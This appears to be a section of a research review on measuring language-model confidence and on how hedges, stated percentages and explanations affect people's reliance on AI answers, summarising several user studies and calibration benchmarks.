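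### Sources of confidence

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "A" can serve as the confidence in answer A. For a short written answer, developers can ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the token "true". Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure, because the probability of a particular wording is not the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a model might give the answer Paris a total probability of 100% but split it equally between the wordings "Paris" and "It's Paris", so that each has a probability of only 50%.

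Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared this method with token probabilities. In the task, a person describes a puzzle piece, for example as "the pink spiral piece", and the model has to pick it out of 24. GPT-4.1 picked the right piece 53% of the time.

| Confidence value | Average | ECE | Area under the curve |
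|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Stated probability | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The uncorrected token probabilities were far too high. Temperature scaling fixed most of this, but none of the three values separated right picks from wrong ones well. Token probabilities were also unavailable for the newer models in the study, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

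The quality of stated percentages varies greatly between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and computed each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time.

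This doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. But no calibrated model can expect a score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite, which scored higher, was clearly miscalibrated. It was also newer than several models that did better, so developers can't assume that an update will improve calibration. Small models can be worse still. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

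A model's confidence can also be measured by how often it repeats an answer. If it answers the same question 50 times and gives the most common answer 31 times, its confidence is 62%. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used this method with an AI that checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Its overall accuracy was 87.7%, so it was right on about 92% of the others. Agreement therefore separated right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, but it requires about 50 times as much computing as a single answer. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, since its confidence is then 100%.

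Some methods combine these sources. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) asks a model the same question repeatedly and averages the percentages it states for the answers that agree. This gave an ECE of 0.18 on questions like those in the model's training and 0.31 on other kinds. Further training reduced them to 0.10 and 0.18. A model calibrated on one set of questions may therefore be poorly calibrated on the questions in an experiment.

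### Separating the answer, its confidence and the reasons

One of the questions in an experiment by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, concerns a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. People have to say what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. The correct answer is their velocity. With an invented confidence value of 80%, the conditions would look like this:

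| Condition | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Velocity |
| Confidence baseline | Velocity, 80% |
| Reasons without confidence | Velocity. The carts stick together, so they move at the same speed in the same direction. |
| Explanation condition | The same answer and reasons, with 80% |

Experimenters should generate the answer, confidence and reasons once and show each group the relevant parts. If they ask the model for a short answer in one condition and a reasoned answer in another, the answers may differ, and the groups would be judging different predictions.

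Researchers should check the model's explanations for hedges. A phrase such as "I'm not completely sure" gives some information about confidence, even to participants who aren't shown a confidence percentage. Deleting the hedges better separates the effect of the explanations from the effect of showing confidence, but participants then no longer read what the product's users would. If the product normally shows hedges, researchers can add a condition that keeps them.

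The model's reasons may also include facts or quotations that people couldn't otherwise see. A condition that shows a quoted source without the model's reasoning can separate the value of that information from the effect of the model's argument.

### What people infer from reasons

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people could judge models' answers from the written explanations, without seeing the models' confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people estimated the chance that each answer was right. The area under the curve for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers included many on which the models were unsure, so the models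 were right only about half the time.

In a second experiment, the models wrote long explanations, short ones, or only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers varied the hedges independently of the models' real confidence. People trusted answers with long explanations most, but, as with many explanations in classifier experiments, the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the hedge alone.

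The researchers then analysed only the judgments where the hedge happened to match the model's confidence. There, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. As in Zhang and colleagues' income task, people seldom knew enough to improve on the model. On the questions where they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

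### Hedges in the first person

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For some groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). Everyone could search the internet.

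| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| General hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

The columns come from separate statistical models, so the overall figures are not exact averages. First-person hedges significantly improved overall accuracy, while the smaller gain from general hedges was not significant. Poelitz and colleagues later mistakenly cite the experiment as finding no improvement in accuracy.

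The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably reminded people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They were about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%), which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general.

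Researchers who compare hedged answers with unhedged ones can therefore mistake the effect of reminding people that the model can be wrong for the effect of telling them which answers are more likely to be wrong. Adding a group that sees the same number of hedges in random places would separate the two effects.

The wording of a model's confidence also affects how much people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". These figures are rough, because each phrase seems to have had only about 25 judgments. Still, showing confidence as a percentage is safer for the baseline, since experimenters can compare it directly with accuracy.

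### Hedges that mark the wrong answers

In a second part of their study, Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges that do contain information. They showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task, in which the AI reported placing a piece that the person giving instructions could not see. Participants said whether they would accept the move. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

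| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's stated probabilities | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description helped because people could compare it with the instruction. If the person had asked for a pink spiral and the AI described a blue one, something had gone wrong.

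The researchers placed the hedges in the third row using the correct answers, which no real system would have. These hedges marked about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The hedges in the fourth row marked 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, these hedges contained almost no information. People still responded to them, and rejected many right moves as a result.

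This clearly shows that a confidence signal needs good discrimination, but it doesn't show what a description adds to displayed confidence, because every group that saw hedges also saw descriptions. Participants were also judging recordings, so they lost nothing by rejecting a move.

### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing explanations with confidence alone. (The experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.) They asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty percentage, and could open two documents that the AI had used. Of the three groups, one also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain.

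| What people saw | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Also an explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Also an explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between groups were not significant, but with about 70 people in each group, a comparison of two groups in the last column is uncertain by at least eight percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful effect.

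The explanations did change how people worked. People who saw no explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that saw one. Those groups apparently read the explanation instead of some of the documents. When the documents are easy to open, an explanation may save effort without improving decisions.

The certainty values made this a weak baseline. The researchers chose claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts, so the values couldn't help people spot errors. People still used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. The values were also hard to interpret. For one claim, the AI's verdict was "False" with 31% certainty, which would normally mean the claim was probably true. But the researchers had derived the percentage from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its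 probabilities, so it was not the chance that the verdict was right.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help for people checking facts, with an average of 72 people in each group. Their main analysis covers only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower.

People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, raised this to 73.3%. No other kind of help improved accuracy significantly. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together, they were right on 84% of the sentences the AI got right, but were significantly less accurate than people without help on those it got wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right (79.3% accuracy, against 71.3% without help) and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64.0% against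 61.5%).

Showing the verdict with its confidence also significantly increased overreliance, while showing the verdict alone did not. This doesn't prove that adding confidence increased overreliance, because the researchers did not report a direct comparison of the two groups. Confidence was low on every sentence in the analysis, so it could hardly help people choose which verdicts to accept.

The researchers had already used confidence to divide the work, letting the AI decide the sentences it was sure about and giving the rest to people. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people saw quotations. An organisation that divides work like this should test explanations on the low-confidence cases its staff will receive, with confidence values from that narrow range.

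In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them with the low-confidence sentences, and the full display made them significantly less accurate.

### A live trivia tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, each team first agreed on an answer. It then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence value and an explanation, and chose a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing the correct AI answer whenever there was one would have scored 77.6%.

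Confidence was a poor guide when the AIs disagreed. On the question about boron and fluorine, one AI answered "carbon" with 93% confidence and the other "nitrogen" with 87%. The team kept its own answer, nitrogen, which was right. An observer who watched recordings of the games found that teams cited confidence as the reason for 2.2% of their decisions and were right in only 52.3% of those cases. The sample is small, at most about 30 of the 1,440 decisions.

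Different developers had built the AIs, and nobody had put their confidence values on a common scale. An answer with 93% confidence from one system could therefore be less likely to be correct than an answer with 87% confidence from another. Anyone who displays answers from several models should first calibrate each model on the same questions.

Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when they saw one. Evidence from the question was also among the best predictors the researchers measured, both of whether an AI was right and of whether people chose its answer. Other features misled people, who preferred explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

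These are correlations, and clues may be easier for AIs to cite on easier questions. Every AI answer also came with both confidence and an explanation, so we can't tell from the tournament what either one added.

### Comparison with classifiers

For both language models and classifiers, information people can check is more useful than reasons that merely sound convincing. The quotations in the fact-checking task and the descriptions of puzzle pieces worked much like the Wikipedia sentence in González and colleagues' experiment. People also respond to confidence in both settings, even when it is uninformative.

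Doubt, however, seems more valuable with language models. People in the income task had only their own guesses to use instead, but a person who doubts a medical answer can look it up. This may be why even random hedges improved accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Experimenters should therefore let participants search if real users can, and record how often they search.

The effort required is often reversed too. A language model may write its reasons without being asked, while a good confidence value may require dozens of repeated answers or a separate calibration step. Developers may therefore be tempted to keep the reasons and skip the confidence, but the reasons still need the same test as any other explanation. A proper test would show people a language model's answers with well-calibrated, informative confidence and vary only whether they also see its reasons, and none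 of these experiments did that.
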